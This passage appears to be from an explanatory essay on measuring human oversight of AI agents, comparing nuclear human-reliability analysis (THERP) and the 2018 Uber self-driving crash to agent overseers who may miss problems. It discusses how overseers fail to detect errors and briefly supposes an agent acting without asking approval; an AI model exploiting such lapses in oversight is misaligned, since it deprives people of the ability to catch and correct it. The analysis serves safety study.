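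THERP drew on human performance data that Swain and his colleagues collected in the 1960s, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. By 1975, Swain had set out how to apply the method to nuclear power. Agent evaluators have only a few small experiments, and these cover very different tasks.

Even with better data, they could not copy the method directly. An operator follows a known procedure with a limited number of valves and switches, so an analyst can list most possible mistakes beforehand. An agent can choose from a huge number of commands, and its next version may make different mistakes. A table of checkers' failure rates could go out of date much faster than one for a power plant.

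A fatal self-driving car crash shows what can happen when a company relies on an overseer without making sure that person is watching. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers inadequately and doing too little to prevent automation complacency.

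In the terms used for agents, the safety driver was an overseer who could intervene, but her presence did not ensure detection. A crash-free test record could have reflected the software's driving, the drivers' interventions or both. Hsu and colleagues draw on research into drivers who take over from automation. They propose measuring how long a person takes to respond to an agent's request for help and how long that person takes to regain competent control.

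We can't calculate how often safety drivers miss hazards from the crash alone, because we would also need to know how many hazards they caught. A driver may also have only a few seconds to act, while most approval requests wait for an answer, so a brief lapse of attention may be less dangerous for a programmer. But if the agent acts without asking and the programmer has to notice the problem and stop it, their position is much closer to the driver's.
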